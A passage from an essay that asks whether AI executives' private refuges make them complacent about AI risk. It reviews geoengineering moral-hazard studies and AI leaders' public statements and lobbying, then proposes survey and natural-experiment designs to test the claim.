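| Merk and colleagues (2015) | Willingness to invest in cutting emissions | Rose |
| Cherry and colleagues (2021) | Support for a carbon tax | Rose |
| Fairbrother (2016) | Willingness to pay taxes | None |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Donations, petitions, policy support, intentions | None detected |
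| Antoan and colleagues | Support for cutting emissions | None on average |
| Merk and Wagner | Support for an environmental charity | Little or none |

Only Raimi and colleagues found substitution, and the size of the effect depended on how they described the technology. Ordinary people therefore don't seem to relax much when they hear about a possible backup.

This evidence may not apply to elites. Olaf Corry, replying to Antoan and colleagues on a geoengineering mailing list, objected that elites would probably have more say over geoengineering than the public, so surveys of the public don't show what governments will do. Douglas MacMartin, on the same list, agreed that opinion polls are a poor guide to policy, but doubted that geoengineering would make people stop cutting emissions any more than airbags make them run red lights. Corry's objection is even stronger for private refuges,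 because some of their owners also make decisions about AI.

### What AI leaders have signed and done

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Sutskever, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* notes that Kevin Scott of Microsoft was one of the few executives from the biggest technology companies to sign it. Zuckerberg had long been dismissive. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical".

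Sutskever's case doesn't fit well with the idea that refuges make people careless. In July 2023, the same summer he was telling colleagues about a bunker, OpenAI announced that he and Jan Leike would lead a new team to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In November he joined the board members who dismissed Altman, though he said within days that he regretted it. He left in May 2024 and soon co-founded Safe Superintelligence, so he was still trying to build the technology that had made him want a bunker.

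In September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Exame (2026), in an article that also lists billionaires' bunkers, reported that Altman and Musk publicly backed the essay and that Hassabis agreed with it. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If he follows through, that would require more of him than signing a statement.

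The same people have also carried on racing and resisted some regulation:

- **March 2023:** Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month.
- **June 2023:** Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of their AI law. A month earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate to license powerful models.
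- **May 2024:** OpenAI dissolved the team that Sutskever and Leike had led.
- **August 2024:** OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of advanced AI.
- **May 2025:** Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous".

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", NDTV reported.

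### Owners and non-owners behave alike

Coxon's charge applies equally to Altman, who has talked about his gas masks and guns, and to Amodei, who has no known refuge. The dispute over SB 1047 also didn't divide leaders with escape plans from those without. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed the bill, though Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no reported refuge. Musk, who promotes Mars as a backup for humanity, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Executives without known refuges may have secret ones, but competition and the hope of profit are enough to explain why all these companies kept developing AI.

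Racing is therefore very weak evidence of moral hazard. Suppose someone starts with even odds that refuges make AI leaders careless. Suppose too that leaders would keep racing with probability 0.95 if refuges had this effect, and 0.90 if they didn't, because of competition. Seeing them race should raise the estimate from 50 per cent only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51, or 51 per cent.

A refuge owner's signature on a warning is equally poor evidence that the refuge does no harm, because worried people tend both to prepare and to warn. Levine and Modell found that people who worried more about war were more likely to favour shelters, and that those who still planned to build one were much more pessimistic about the chances of war than those who had dropped the idea. Refuge owners in the AI industry might likewise sign more warnings than their colleagues, even if each of them would have done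 more without a refuge.

Warnings may also serve a company's interests. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to answer unwelcome science by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies distract from unfavourable evidence by flooding the debate with possible future risks. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* thinks Altman's conduct is consistent with stressing the danger while that helped OpenAI raise money and playing it down once safety became less profitable. If so, his statements are a poor guide to how safe he feels.

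### What would test the claim

Researchers would first need to know who owns a refuge and when they got it. Listed American companies must report what they spend on guarding their executives, but not the shelters that executives buy for themselves. A regulator could ask the heads of AI companies what type of refuge they own and when they bought it, without asking where it is. Owners would still object to the intrusion, and some might put the property in a relative's name.

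Surveys of senior people are feasible. The research organisation Just Capital surveyed 103 corporate executives and 100 institutional investors about AI for its *Wave 2 AI Report* (2026). Researchers could ask executives how likely their plans are to keep them alive in each of four scenarios: mass unemployment, a seizure of power, an infrastructure collapse and an attack by a hostile AI. They could also ask how much of their present lives would be left afterwards. The answers would show how much of the loss each executive thinks his refuge would prevent, which determines the strength of any moral hazard. Researchers could then ask whether the executives would accept binding limits on training AI models, and at what cost to their companies.

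A survey of that size could detect only a large effect. Suppose half of 103 executives had refuges, in line with Hoffman's guess about Silicon Valley billionaires, and support for limits was somewhere near 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between owners and non-owners, the gap would have to be about

2.8 × √(0.25 ÷ 51 + 0.25 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.28, or 28 percentage points.

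Detecting a gap of 10 points would take nearly 800 people, far more than the number who run the leading AI companies, so researchers would also have to include directors, investors and senior engineers.

With purchase dates, they could also compare an owner's conduct before and after. Suppose a company supported half of all proposed safety rules before its chief executive bought a refuge and 35 per cent afterwards. If support at rival companies, whose heads had bought nothing, fell from 50 to 40 per cent over the same years, the refuge could account for at most

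(50 − 35) − (50 − 40) = 5 percentage points,

assuming that both companies would otherwise have changed in the same way. Even those 5 points might come from whatever prompted the purchase, such as a new fear or a sudden rise in the owner's wealth.

People who tried to get a refuge and failed would make a better comparison, because they presumably had similar fears. Thiel would belong to this group because the authorities refused his planned lodge at Wanaka, although he already had a house in New Zealand. Shelter companies could supply larger numbers. Vivos had about four applications for every planned place in 2012. If a company allocated places by lottery, winners and losers would differ only by chance. Researchers could then compare the two groups' campaign donations and how often they voted, which are public record in much of the United States. Few of the applicants would run AI companies,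 but the comparison would show whether having a place in a bunker changes what people do about the danger it is meant to protect them from.

The geoengineering experiments suggest an easier design, which would not require asking anyone whether they own a bunker. Researchers could randomly choose half of a group of AI executives and investors, explain to them why a bunker would probably fail against a hostile AI, and tell the rest nothing. If confidence in refuges had been making some of them complacent, those who heard the explanation should be more willing than the rest to accept limits on AI.
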